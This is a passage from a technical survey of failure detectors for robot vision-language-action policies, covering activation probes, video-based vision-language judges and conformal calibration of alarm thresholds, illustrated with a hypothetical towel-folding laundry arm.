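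The probe was poor at identifying the type of failure on unseen tasks. In simulation, its balanced accuracy was up to 79% higher than always guessing the most common type. If all ten types occur in the test, that guess scores 10%, so the probe scored at most about 18%. On the real robot, it was only 8% better than the guess, or about 11%. A robot couldn't safely rely on this alone to choose between retrying a grasp and calling a person. The true type was more often among the probe's top three choices. VLA-TuG also comes with statistical bounds on both missed failures and false alarms, which depend on how engineers set its threshold.

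### Results on unseen tasks

All four later papers ran SAFE on their own test rollouts, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows results on unseen tasks. Where a paper tested two versions of a method, the table gives the better one. "Early detection" is Podolinsky and colleagues' measure.

| Test | Measure | New probe | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes, π0.5 on VLABench | AUROC | 90.0% | 89.6% |
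| Hide-and-Seek, OpenVLA on Libero-10 | Balanced accuracy | 83.4% | 77.5% |
| Hide-and-Seek, π0 on Libero-10 | Balanced accuracy | 89.2% | 80.1% |
| Hide-and-Seek, π0.5 on VLABench | Balanced accuracy | 71.3% | 64.1% |
| FailureSpot, π0 on Libero-10 | AUROC | 81.8% | 67.7% |
| FailureSpot, π0-FAST on Libero-10 | AUROC | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| FailureSpot, OpenVLA on Libero-10 | AUROC | 56.1% | 57.2% |
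| VLA-TuG, π0.5 on Libero-10 | Early detection | 47.9% | 39.9% |
| VLA-TuG, GR00T-N1.7 on Libero-10 | Early detection | 47.4% | 51.2% |
| VLA-TuG, new skills in Libero-X | Early detection | 39.0% | 30.1% |
| VLA-TuG, real robot | Early detection | 25.8% | 25.1% |

Only figures in the same row are comparable. AUROC and balanced accuracy give full credit for an alarm at the last step, but early detection gives none once the failure has begun. The two papers that report AUROC also used different tasks and amounts of training data. Even within a row, the researchers had more reason to get the best results from their own method than from SAFE.

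Only the detection rates from Bhardwaj and colleagues' test are given here at a single stated false-alarm rate. In that test, SAFE caught more failures than the newer probe.

### How general the signs are

SAFE's central claim is that activations contain signs of failure common to different tasks. The paper supports this with a two-dimensional plot of π0-FAST's activations on Libero-10, in which failing rollouts from different tasks gather in one region, the "failure zone". The plot colours points from failed rollouts by time, and the late steps of those rollouts also lie in this zone. If successful rollouts end as soon as the task is complete, they have few steps that late. The zone could partly reflect how long the arm has been running, or that it has stopped moving.

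Results on unseen tasks are stronger evidence, but they depend on how new the tasks are. Tasks held out from Libero-10 still resemble the training tasks. In *SAFE*, SAFE-MLP was trained on seven tasks and reached an AUROC of 73.5% with OpenVLA on unseen tasks. Ma and colleagues trained it on only three tasks and got 54.5%, close to guessing. The two tests differed in other ways, but too few training tasks is a likely reason for the lower score. VLA-TuG's large drop on new skills also suggests that narrow training limits these probes. A probe trained on picking and placing may recognise a missed grasp on a new object, but there is no reason to expect it to recognise a badly pushed button.

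A probe could also score well by recognising difficult tasks. If the laundry arm spoils half of all bath mats and hardly any hand towels, a probe that only detects bath mats would score well without detecting any failure. Both SAFE's tests on the real arm and the hardware tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues prevent this by using as many successes as failures for every task. The Libero-10 tests keep each task's natural failure rate, so their main protection is the use of held-out tasks.

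Bhardwaj and colleagues also checked whether the signs are specific to a robot policy. They trained the same kind of progress probe on PaliGemma, the general vision-language model underlying π0.5, which had not learned any robot actions. In this comparison, the AUROC was 88% for PaliGemma and 93% for π0.5. Learning to act seems to help, but most of the signal was available from a model that only interprets images and text.

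### Elapsed time as a shortcut

Some of these probes may work partly as timers, like the useless running sum that separated long failed rollouts from shorter successful ones.

The progress probe's score explicitly includes elapsed time. In the running-sum example, good folds took at most 60 replannings and failed attempts ran to a limit of 75. If the average good fold takes 50, a probe that ignores the activations and always estimates that half the task remains gives a score of 0.5 − (1 − t/50) after t replannings. This score peaks at 0.7 in the slowest good fold and at 1.0 in every failed attempt, so its AUROC is 100%.

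A perfect progress probe also has an AUROC of 100%, but it warns earlier than the blind probe. Its score peaks at 0.2 in the slowest good fold, so engineers can set the threshold there. If the arm stalls halfway through a fold, the alarm sounds at the 36th replanning. The blind probe needs a threshold of 0.7, and its alarm sounds at the 61st.

SAFE-MLP has a similar weakness because it adds up its outputs. A threshold that changes over time doesn't fully prevent this. When Park and colleagues calibrate their thresholds, they extend short successful rollouts by repeating the final score, so the threshold levels off once most successful rollouts have ended, while the total in a failed rollout keeps growing.

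Several results suggest that elapsed time helps SAFE-MLP. Park and colleagues found that its alarms came after the start of the failure in three of four tests. With OpenVLA on unseen tasks, they were late by an average of 27% of the rollout's length. In the same paper's simulations, SAFE-MLP's balanced accuracy on unseen tasks was 9 to 19 points higher than that of SAFE-LSTM, which doesn't add up its outputs. That advantage disappeared in Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, where late alarms earn no credit. Across their six unseen settings, SAFE-MLP averaged 35% and SAFE-LSTM 37%.

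Other results are hard to explain by time alone. In two successful rollouts on the real robot, SAFE-MLP's total stopped rising once the task was complete, whereas a timer would have kept rising. Bhardwaj and colleagues also built a progress probe on Robometer, a vision-language model trained to judge robot videos. The probe's score included the same elapsed-time term, but its AUROC was only 61%.

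Another experiment by Park and colleagues helps test whether the probe relies only on elapsed time, though they designed it for a different purpose. They had π0 propose several action chunks at each step and carried out the one with the lowest predicted risk of failure. The success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%. All the candidates at a given step share the same elapsed time, so if the gain is real, the probe must have used other information to rank them.

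Bhardwaj, Park and Ma do not report how well a plain timer would do on their rollouts, which would be the most direct control. Labelling individual steps, as Ma and colleagues do, doesn't remove the problem, because every step after a failure begins counts as failing, so failing steps tend to be late ones. VLA-TuG is better protected because its training leaves out the long tail of each failed rollout and its main measure excludes alarms that come after the failure.

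### What failure examples add

A probe can learn from failure examples which departures from normal behaviour matter. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulation, these examples raised the detection rate at 5% false alarms from 64% for the progress probe, which had none, to 72–77% for SAFE. SAFE also had failure data on the real arm, but the progress probe was better there at separating failing steps from normal ones on unseen tasks, with an AUROC of 81% against 60% for SAFE-MLP.

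Collecting failures takes longer as the policy improves. The laundry arm fails in 2% of rollouts, so it would need about 1,500 rollouts, or nearly four days, to produce 30 failures on one task. At a failure rate of 0.2%, it would need more than a month. Nobody should deliberately collect failures such as hitting a worker.

Retraining the policy changes its activations, so engineers have to retrain the probe. This takes 6.8 seconds for VLA-TuG. Engineers can reuse the old demonstrations for a progress probe by passing them through the new network, but failures recorded from the old policy are less useful because the new policy may fail in different ways.

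The progress probe, trained only on successes, detects delay, so it may miss an arm that pours bleach instead of softener without slowing down. A probe trained on failures might catch this if its examples included similar mistakes. Neither kind can reliably detect a planted backdoor if the trigger never appeared in the training rollouts.

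## Judging progress with vision-language models

If a robot arm meant to fold towels instead folds a worker's jacket smoothly, or hovers over a towel without touching it, every anomaly score based on its action plans can stay low. A person who knows the task would notice either problem within seconds of watching the video. Some alarms try to automate this check by giving a vision-language model a written description of the task and a video of the rollout so far, and asking whether the robot is making progress.

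Agia and colleagues built such a judge into Sentinel to catch the steady failures that STAC, its score for erratic plans, misses.

### What Sentinel asks the model

Sentinel takes about one camera frame per second and sends the model all the frames since the start of the rollout. The accompanying text describes the model's role as a monitor, the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model then works through four steps:

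1. It writes its own questions about how the robot and the objects have moved.
2. It answers them in visual detail.
3. It compares the progress so far with the time remaining.
4. It finishes with "ok" or "failure".

The descriptions of the video were more accurate when the model wrote the questions than when the researchers supplied them. The researchers also made the task descriptions very specific. The description for pushing a chair under a table requires the chair to move fairly straight, without turning, until its seat is under the tabletop. If the description for the laundry task only said "fold the cloth", the model could reasonably answer "ok" while the arm folded a jacket.

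The prompt includes the elapsed time because unfinished work can look the same as failed work. If the limit is 60 seconds, a towel folded once is good progress after 20 seconds but almost certainly a failure after 58. The prompt also instructs the model to answer "failure" only if the robot is unlikely to finish in time.

GPT-4o took an average of 14.0 seconds to reply. Agia and colleagues considered this acceptable because Sentinel relies on STAC to detect urgent failures. They queried the model only twice per rollout, which saves money and gives the scene time to change. The delay matters little if the arm is hovering over a towel, but an arm pouring bleach could empty the bottle before the model replies.

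The delay was also long compared with the test tasks. One simulated task, covering an object with a cloth, had a limit of 13 seconds, so the average reply would have arrived after the attempt was over. The researchers tested the detectors on recorded rollouts, and the reported detection times evidently exclude this delay, since GPT-4o's were as early as 5.6 seconds on the cloth task. On a box-closing task with a limit of 24 seconds, GPT-4o detected failures after about 21 or 22 seconds on average. In live use, it would have been better suited to checking finished attempts than to warning of failures early.

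### What the video judge adds to STAC

The table shows the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate. Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does. The judge was GPT-4o, except in the covering task, where it was a majority vote over three prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Task and main type of failure | STAC | Video judge | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% |
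| Closing a box, no progress | 65% / 3% | 88% / 11% | 96% / 14% |
| Covering an object, no progress | 12% / 7% | 85% / 7% | 88% / 11% |
| Pushing a real chair, erratic | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% |

The covering task is the strongest evidence for using a video judge. The policy tended to let go of the cloth before reaching the object, but its plans stayed consistent, so STAC missed nearly all the failures. In the first box test, the judge missed almost a quarter of the failures because erratic movements were harder to see in the video.

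Adding the judge is only worthwhile if the policy fails in ways that STAC misses. In the first box test, the judge raised the detection rate by one percentage point and more than doubled the false-alarm rate. At those rates, the laundry's needless stops would rise from about 24 to 51 a day, and the judge would catch almost no extra failures. At the rates from the second box test, needless stops would rise from about 12 to 55 a day, but Sentinel would catch nearly all the failures instead of two-thirds. STAC's statistical bound on false alarms doesn't cover the combination, and Agia and colleagues don't claim it does.

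The judge did best on the real chair, perhaps because its training data is closer to real images than to simulated ones. However, this test had only ten failures and ten successes.

### Faster judges trained on robot video

Newer judges are often smaller models trained on robot recordings. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) started with a vision-language model with about four billion weights and trained it on more than a million recordings. They say general models without such training often give noisy or inconsistent estimates of progress.

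Robometer estimates progress at each frame as a number between 0 and 1. For a successful demonstration with T frames, the training target at frame t is t/T. Failed attempts have no obvious target, so the model also learns to pick which of two videos shows an instruction being carried out better.

Two further kinds of training example teach the model about smooth but unhelpful movement. In one, the researchers pair a video with the instruction for a different task and set its progress to zero, so a neatly folded jacket should score zero if the instruction was to fold a towel. In the other, they play part of a successful video backwards, with progress targets that fall over time, so that the model learns to recognise when a robot undoes its work. They also cut every training video to eight frames so that the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

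In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) turned Robometer into an alarm. They trained it further on their own successful and failed rollouts, then used other successful rollouts to set a lower limit on progress for each moment. Each estimate took 0.109 seconds, nearly 130 times faster than GPT-4o's reply in Sentinel. On the simulated Libero-10 tasks, the alarm's balanced accuracy was 73.9% for OpenVLA and 83.1% for π0.

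Liu and colleagues also trained a much smaller detector that uses only the current camera images, without a written instruction. It scored 74.4% and 83.8%, and took less than 0.01 seconds. Random network distillation, which is trained only on successes, reached 87.4% for π0. The larger model's general knowledge therefore gave it no visible advantage on tasks that appeared in training.

ReAP's full monitor also predicts how the scene will look after the planned movements and estimates the risk of failure from that prediction. For OpenVLA, this raised balanced accuracy from 74.4% to 77.0%. In failed rollouts, the average warning came 33% of the way through instead of 45%, with missed failures counted as warnings at the end.

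### Making failures from successful recordings

Recorded failures are scarce, so Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, create them by altering successful runs. In simulation, they change the robot's movements so that it leaves the gripper open, misses the grasp, picks up the wrong object or puts the right one in the wrong place.

They consider image-editing models too physically unreliable to fake a different outcome in a real recording, so they change the instruction so that it no longer matches the images, or replace the final image with the first so that the robot seems to have done nothing. The laundry could use the same edits to turn a recording of a good fold into an example of the wrong task or a stall. The full dataset, which also includes faulty written plans, has over 36,000 examples.

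Guardian is an eight-billion-parameter model trained on this data. Rather than watching continuous video, it compares images taken before and after each subtask with a description of what should have changed. On three benchmarks of real images that it had not trained on, it judged 86%, 77% and 85% of subtasks correctly, compared with 80%, 77% and 79% for GPT-4o. It did worst on the benchmark in which a policy controlled the robot, which suggests that failures made from successful attempts don't fully substitute for those a policy produces itself.

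Guardian takes 4.3 seconds to reply when it writes out its reasoning. A version that was trained on written reasoning but answers directly takes 0.68 seconds and is about two percentage points less accurate on subtasks.

Checking every subtask gives the judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose folding a towel has four subtasks and the judge wrongly rejects 23% of good ones, independently each time. It would reject at least one subtask in 65% of good folds. These false rejections do less harm in Guardian because the robot replans or tries again instead of stopping.

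Pacaud and colleagues tested this on a real arm, with 60 attempts under normal conditions and 60 in which people moved or swapped objects:

| Judge | Successes, normal (of 60) | Successes, disturbed (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| Same base model without failure training | 28 | 25 |
| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

The untrained judge helped when people interfered but made the robot less successful in normal conditions. We would expect this from a judge that often rejects good work, because needless retries do little harm when most attempts are failing anyway.

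### Quick screening and slow reasoning

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, which uses a small model to find unusual scenes and a larger one to decide whether they matter. The larger model therefore doesn't have to examine every frame.

An object detector first lists what the camera sees in words. A small language model then converts the description into an embedding e, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. AESOP compares e with the embeddings eᵢ from normal operation. The simplest of its scores is:

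score(e) = −max over i of (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

The fraction is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and smaller when their directions differ. If the laundry's records contain many descriptions of softener bottles and none of bleach, "a leaking bleach bottle" should score higher than "a softener bottle". Sinha and colleagues included a leaking bleach bottle among the anomalies in their tests of a warehouse robot.

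The screening stage runs 20 times a second on a computer that a drone can carry. When the score crosses the threshold, the larger model reads the description and decides whether to carry on or use one of several fallbacks. In written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. When it had to answer immediately, the figures were 65% and 6%. FIDeL's language-model filter has a role similar to the larger model's, but works from images.

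The robot also has to stay safe while it waits for the answer. AESOP plans a route to each fallback and makes the routes identical for as long as the answer might take. The drone follows this shared part first, usually slowing down, so every fallback is still available when the answer comes. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback the model chose, compared with 23% of the time with a planner that ignored the delay.

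Those simulations allowed 1.5 seconds for a reply. In the researchers' timing tests, GPT-4 with reasoning took an average of 18.88 seconds and GPT-3.5 took 3.10 seconds. The planner's guarantee only holds if the reply arrives in the time allowed. A late reply is a serious problem for a drone in flight, but much less of one for a laundry arm that can safely stop and wait.

In its main experiments, AESOP sets the threshold so that about 5% of normal observations exceed it. At 20 observations a second, that would average about one needless query a second, so a working robot would need a stricter threshold. AESOP also can't replace a progress judge, because it checks what is in the scene rather than how the task is going. A badly folded towel may get the same description as a well-folded one.

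### Changing the model, the prompt or the camera

Sentinel's results depended heavily on which model it used. The table gives detection and false-alarm rates with the same basic video prompt for the two tests with mostly steady failures.

| Model | Closing a box | Covering an object |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% / 11% | 100% / 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% / 69% | 79% / 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98% / 43% | 100% / 100% |

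GPT-4o performed best on the box task but was nearly useless on the cloth task, where it misread the videos and flagged almost every success as a failure. Agia and colleagues used the better model for each task, so their combined results are probably optimistic for a new task on which nobody has compared the models. Models released since 2024 may be more consistent, but an engineer should still test one on the intended task before relying on it.

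The prompt also matters. In the covering task, adding a video of a successful rollout raised Claude's detection rate from 79% to 94% and its false-alarm rate from 16% to 23%. Adding pictures of the finished task instead gave a detection rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. When Pacaud and colleagues used Sentinel's style of prompt with GPT-4o, its accuracy at judging subtasks fell from 79% to 66% on one benchmark and barely changed on the other two. They think the prompt restricted the model's reasoning. The comparison is a little unfair because Sentinel's prompt was meant for continuous video.

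There is less evidence about camera angle. Agia and colleagues expect a judge to do worse with images from unusual camera positions. Pacaud and colleagues found that using several camera views instead of one raised accuracy on subtasks from 72% to 83%, but only to 74% when they pasted the views into a single picture. This suggests that one camera often misses important details, such as whether the gripper is holding a plate. A more direct test would be to record the same rollouts from several angles and compare the judge's answers.

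### Slow work and near misses

Elapsed time helps a judge that can see the task's progress, but a judge that can't may treat it as a reason to sound the alarm. When GPT-4o received only the latest image of the box instead of the video, it raised a false alarm in every successful rollout. It hadn't seen the open lids at the start and couldn't tell that they were now closed, so it answered "failure" once time ran out.

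The Robometer alarm in Liu and colleagues' tests can also go off when the robot is working correctly but slowly, because the lower limit on progress depends on elapsed time. If normal towels take 40 seconds and a heavy bath towel takes 60, a sound fold of the bath towel is a third complete after 20 seconds. The limit at that point might be 40%, which would trigger the alarm. The laundry could include bath towels in the calibration rollouts, but the alarm would then take longer to detect a stall on an ordinary towel.

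Judges also miss failures that look almost like successes. Liu and colleagues found that Robometer gave fairly high progress scores to some failed rollouts, and Guardian accepted a grasp even though the robot had failed to pick up the plate. A fold that is three centimetres off would be similarly hard to judge.

### When the judge and the policy make the same mistake

A video judge is most useful if it can recognise mistakes that the policy can't. It is less likely to do so when it and the policy come from similar models. A VLA usually starts as a vision-language model that researchers then train to produce movements. If that model confuses white bleach bottles with white softener bottles, a judge built on the same model may approve the policy's mistake.

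Suppose a judge misses 10% of failures when its errors are unrelated to the policy's. If half of the failures come from misread objects, and a judge with the same base model as the policy repeats 60% of those misreadings and misses 10% of the other failures, it misses 35% overall. A second judge built on the same model might hardly help.

No one seems to have directly measured how often this happens. Sentinel's results provide little evidence about it, because its policies were small networks trained separately for each task. They used three-dimensional point clouds, while the judge used ordinary video, so the two had little chance of making the same visual mistake. The risk is greater in designs such as VLAC, which, according to Liang and colleagues, trains a VLA to estimate changes in progress as well as to act.

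Researchers could measure the effect by running two judges with different base models on the same policy's failures and checking whether the judge related to the policy misses more. They would also need to test both judges on failures from an unrelated policy, to see whether that judge is simply worse overall. Until somebody does this, a judge from a different model family would be safer for the laundry, and a barcode reader that checks the bottle before the arm pours would be safer still.

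## Setting the alarm threshold

Every alarm needs a threshold, the score above which the robot stops. Conformal calibration sets it by ranking the scores of good rollouts, which bounds the chance that the next good rollout will cross it. This requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. An engineer could instead set the threshold just above the scores of a few good rollouts, but wouldn't know how often the next good rollout would cross it.

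### A threshold from ranks

Suppose the laundry records M successful folds and notes the highest score in each. The next good fold happens under the same conditions and also has a highest score. That makes M + 1 numbers that arose in the same way, so the new one is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The chance that it exceeds the k-th smallest of the recorded scores is therefore (M + 1 − k)/(M + 1). To keep this chance at or below an allowed false-alarm rate d, the engineer sets the threshold at the recorded score in position

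k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − d)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 folds and d = 5%, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest recorded score. The next good fold exceeds it only if it ranks highest of all 20, which has a chance of 1 in 20.

The bound applies to whole rollouts because it uses the highest score of each fold. If that score stays below the threshold, so does every other score in the fold. Römer and colleagues use this argument to prove the bound for FIPER's constant threshold.

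With only ten folds, k is 11, but there are only ten scores. Setting the threshold at the largest score gives a false-alarm chance of 1 in 11, or 9.1%. Only an infinite threshold guarantees 5%, and it would never trigger the alarm. In general, a finite threshold needs at least 1/d − 1 good rollouts, which means 19 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 99 for 1%. To limit the laundry to one needless stop among its 392 good folds a day, the engineer would need recordings of 391 good folds, or about a day's folding.

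Some alarms use the ordinary 95th percentile of the recorded scores as the threshold, without the correction from M to M + 1. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector that represents the scene as a graph of objects, does this and treats the resulting false-alarm rate as approximate. The difference is small with hundreds of rollouts, but with ten, the ordinary percentile can be the largest score, in which case the chance of a false alarm is 9.1% rather than the stated 5%.

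Small calibration sets are common in tests on real robots. Römer and colleagues had ten successful rollouts for each of their two real-robot tasks and averaged their results over ten values of d, from 1% to 10%. Under the rank rule, ten rollouts give a finite threshold only at 10%, the most lenient of those values.

### Lucky and unlucky recordings

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 folds that the laundry might have recorded. The laundry has only one set, and its actual false-alarm rate depends on how typical those folds were. If all 19 went unusually smoothly, the largest score is low and the alarm will sound too often.

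Assume the scores are continuous, so that no two are equal. The true rate is then above r only if all 19 recorded peaks fall among the lowest fraction 1 − r of peaks that good folds produce, which has probability (1 − r)^19. Setting r to 5% gives 38%, so more than a third of calibration sets give a true rate above the 5% target. One set in ten gives a rate above 11.4%, which at the laundry means 45 or more needless stops a day when the engineer expected 20. Half of the sets give a rate below 3.6%, which keeps the average at 5%.

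*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) reports the same problem in experiments. Conformal prediction met its bound on average, but many individual failure predictors, each calibrated on a different dataset, did not. The paper favours PAC-Bayes bounds, which hold for all but a chosen share of datasets.

A simpler remedy is to record more folds and still use the largest score as the threshold. With 45 folds, the chance that the true rate exceeds 5% is 0.95^45, or just under 10%, so the engineer can be 90% confident that this particular alarm's rate is at most 5%. The average rate falls to 1 in 46, or 2.2%, so the threshold is higher than the 5% target requires and the alarm will miss more failures. Alternatively, the engineer can keep the 5% average and use more folds to reduce the variation. With 199 folds and the threshold at the 190th-lowest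 score, one set in ten gives a true rate above about 7%.

### Thresholds that change over the rollout

Scores often follow a pattern during a rollout. The score of a towel-folding arm may be low while the arm reaches for the towel and high while the cloth is moving. A constant threshold has to clear the highest peak, which makes it too lenient for the quiet parts. A time-varying band allows for the pattern:

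1. Split the good rollouts into two groups.
2. From the first group, calculate the mean score μ(t) at each time step.
3. For each rollout in the second group, find the largest value of (score − μ(t))/s(t) over the whole rollout. The function s(t) sets how wide the band may be at different times.
4. Rank these values and select one, q, by the same rule as before.
5. Set the threshold at time t to μ(t) + q·s(t).

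Each rollout in the second group again gives a single number, so the rank argument applies to the whole rollout. But only the second group counts towards M, so a band needs more recordings than a constant threshold.

For the laundry arm, suppose s(t) is 1 throughout, q is 1.5, and the highest peak, 5.5, occurs during folding.

| Part of the rollout | Mean score | Constant threshold | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
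| Reaching for the towel | 1 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Folding | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Smoothing the towel flat | 2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

If the arm misses its grasp and the score rises to 3 while the arm is still reaching, the band triggers the alarm but the constant threshold does not.

Xu and colleagues set s(t) either to a constant or to the largest deviation at step t in the first group, after leaving out the most extreme rollouts. The second option makes the band wider at steps where good rollouts vary more.

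They also gave STAC, the score that compares overlapping action plans, a band in place of its original constant threshold. Detection became faster in all eight simulated conditions. When the task was to place a square nut on a rod, the average detection came at step 119 instead of step 352. A successful attempt takes 151 steps on average, so the original alarm usually came too late to be useful. Accuracy, weighted towards the rarer outcome, improved in five conditions and fell in three. It fell from 26% to 5% when the robot had to move a can while the camera was out of position.

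A band also relies on good rollouts keeping to roughly the same schedule. If the laundry arm pauses before it starts folding, it may still be folding at a point where the calibration rollouts had moved on to smoothing. A normal folding score of 4 then exceeds the threshold of 3.5. Römer and colleagues found that bands gave more false alarms than constant thresholds when the policy could do parts of the task in a different order or at an uneven pace.

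They also tried a simpler threshold, set separately at each time step as the mean score plus a fixed number of standard deviations. This threshold is lower, so the alarm sounds earlier, but the chance of a false alarm accumulates over the steps and has no guaranteed limit for a whole rollout.

### FIPER's thresholds compared

Römer and colleagues tested all three thresholds with FIPER, which combines an observation score and a plan-uncertainty score. The AND version raises an alarm when both scores exceed their thresholds at the same time, and the OR version when either one does. The results are averages over five tasks, with detection time given as a share of the maximum rollout length.

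| Rule | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| AND | Band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| AND | Pointwise | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| OR | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| OR | Band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| OR | Pointwise | 100% | 95% | 2% |

FIPER's main results use AND with the pointwise threshold because it did best on a measure that rewards earlier detection. This is the only AND version without a guarantee, and only 65% of successful rollouts finished without an alarm. At the laundry, switching to the band would cut needless stops from about 137 a day to 63, but the alarm would catch about six of the eight spoiled towels instead of seven, and would catch them later. Römer and colleagues conclude that conformal thresholds are better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them.

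The guaranteed thresholds also missed their target, with measured rates of 13% and 16% against an average allowed rate of 5.5%. Römer and colleagues attribute this mainly to the altered scenes in their tests, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They suspect that calibrating on few rollouts, and using the same rollouts to train the observation score, also contributed. A network makes unusually small errors on data it trained on, so calibrating on that data sets the threshold too low.

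The AND rule raises a false alarm only when both scores do, so it cannot have more false alarms than either score alone, and it keeps their guarantee. With OR, the false alarms can add up, so calibrating two scores at 5% each guarantees only that the combined rate is at most 10%. To guarantee 5%, the engineer could calibrate each score at 2.5%, which takes at least 39 rollouts. The measured OR rates are much higher than 10%, which suggests that one score or the other often reacts to an altered scene that the policy can handle.

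No value of d suits every task. Xu and colleagues varied it from 1% to 20% for random network distillation, one of their novelty scores. On the nut task, weighted accuracy rose from 62% to 76% as they allowed more false alarms. The same change reduced weighted accuracy from 90% to 79% when two arms passed a hammer between them and the camera was out of position.

### When conditions change

The rank argument requires the recorded rollouts and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Nineteen folds from one sunny morning aren't exchangeable with a fold at night. Replacing a lamp, switching to thicker towels or retraining the policy also breaks the assumption, and the calculated threshold doesn't show when this has happened.

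Researchers often use thresholds outside the conditions where the guarantee holds. Park and colleagues calibrated their failure probe on familiar tasks and used the same threshold on unseen ones, which they describe as standard practice. They acknowledge that the guarantee depends on exchangeability, but defend applying the threshold to unseen tasks by showing that scores in successful rollouts looked similar on both sets. The check is reasonable, but the laundry could run it only after collecting successful rollouts on the new task, and it could use those to recalibrate the threshold instead.

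Xu and colleagues' hardware tests clearly showed this failure, with some bands flagging nearly every rollout once the scene had changed. The same kind of band had worked despite a displaced camera in simulation, so the harm depends on how strongly a change affects the scores of good rollouts.

The researchers also calibrated new bands on successes from the changed scenes, and these generally worked better. But successes are harder to collect in a scene that the policy handles badly. The policy folded the crumpled towel in 58% of attempts and cleaned the spill with the green towel in 40%, so collecting the 17 and 14 successes used for the new bands would take about 29 and 35 attempts. After the split into two groups, only 13 and 10 of these successes set the width of the band. With so few, the rank rule cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 7.1% for the crumpled towel or 9.1% for the green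 towel.

A new band also accepts any behaviour that appears in the successful runs used to calibrate it. If the arm folds crumpled towels slowly and jerkily, an alarm calibrated on those folds will classify jerky movement as normal.

### Calibrating on altered scenes in advance

An engineer can prepare for changes by altering the scene before calibration. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this with SAFE, the probe that reads a policy's internal activations. In simulation, they added irrelevant objects and reworded the instructions. On a real robot arm, they also changed the background clutter, the objects and their arrangement. They reran the policy in each altered scene, because it might act differently there, and added the new rollouts to the data used to train the probe, set its time-varying threshold, or both.

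The table shows F1 scores averaged over thresholds with d from 10% to 90%. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The last column gives the scores for an alarm that flags every rollout as a failure.

| Policy | SAFE | Altered scenes in calibration | Altered scenes in calibration and training | Always "failure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
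| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Changing only the calibration data made little difference to F1, but it raised the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate for all four policies. The combination did best on that measure, but on the real robot running π0 its F1 was still lower than that of an alarm that always sounds. The constant alarm was hard to beat there because about 58% of the test rollouts must have failed for it to reach 0.73. Even so, the result shows that a large relative improvement can leave an alarm of little practical use.

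Rajaprakash and colleagues alter rollouts to make the calibration data more similar to what the robot will meet, but they don't claim that the altered rollouts are exchangeable with those in deployment. The method therefore helps with the kinds of change that somebody thought to include. Calibrating with orange towels prepares the laundry's alarm for other colours, but probably not for a torn towel.

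Mixing scenes also weakens the guarantee for each scene. Suppose half the towels are white and half are coloured, both in the calibration folds and in the laundry's work. A 5% bound on the overall false-alarm rate allows a rate of 0% on white towels and 10% on coloured ones. If the hotel then switches entirely to coloured towels, the overall rate doubles to 10%. A separate threshold for each colour would avoid this, but each threshold needs its own 19 calibration folds.

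### Bounding the failures that an alarm misses

A bound on false alarms does not limit missed failures. If the laundry replaced its anomaly score with random numbers, conformal calibration would still hold false alarms to 5%. But the alarm would catch only about 5% of failures, because a failure's score would be no more likely to exceed the threshold than a normal run's.

Engineers can apply the same rank rule to failures if they have recorded some. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) collects states in which a person watching the robot judged it had become unsafe. For each of these N error states, the method measures the distance to the nearest other error state. It ranks these distances and sets a radius r equal to the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the allowed miss rate. The alarm sounds whenever the robot comes within r of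 a recorded error state. For a new failure like the recorded ones, the chance that the alarm has not sounded by the time the person would have intervened is at most ε.

The paper also uses this to bound the share of all rollouts that fail without a warning. The laundry arm fails in 2% of rollouts, so if the manager wants that share to be at most 0.5%, ε can be as high as 0.5/2, or 25%. A lower ε requires a larger radius, which brings more harmless states within range.

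A warning also has to arrive early enough to act on. In *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) describe a wrapper that is added to an existing policy and warns of failures with a lead time set by the user. They prove that the rate of failures without such a warning stays below a chosen limit, provided the calibration and test episodes are exchangeable. They train the wrapper to limit false alarms, and its false-alarm rate came close to the lowest possible in small problems where that minimum can be calculated. They tested it on simulated humanoid walking and on a quadcopter avoiding obstacles. When they broke exchangeability, the rate of unwarned failures rose fairly gradually.

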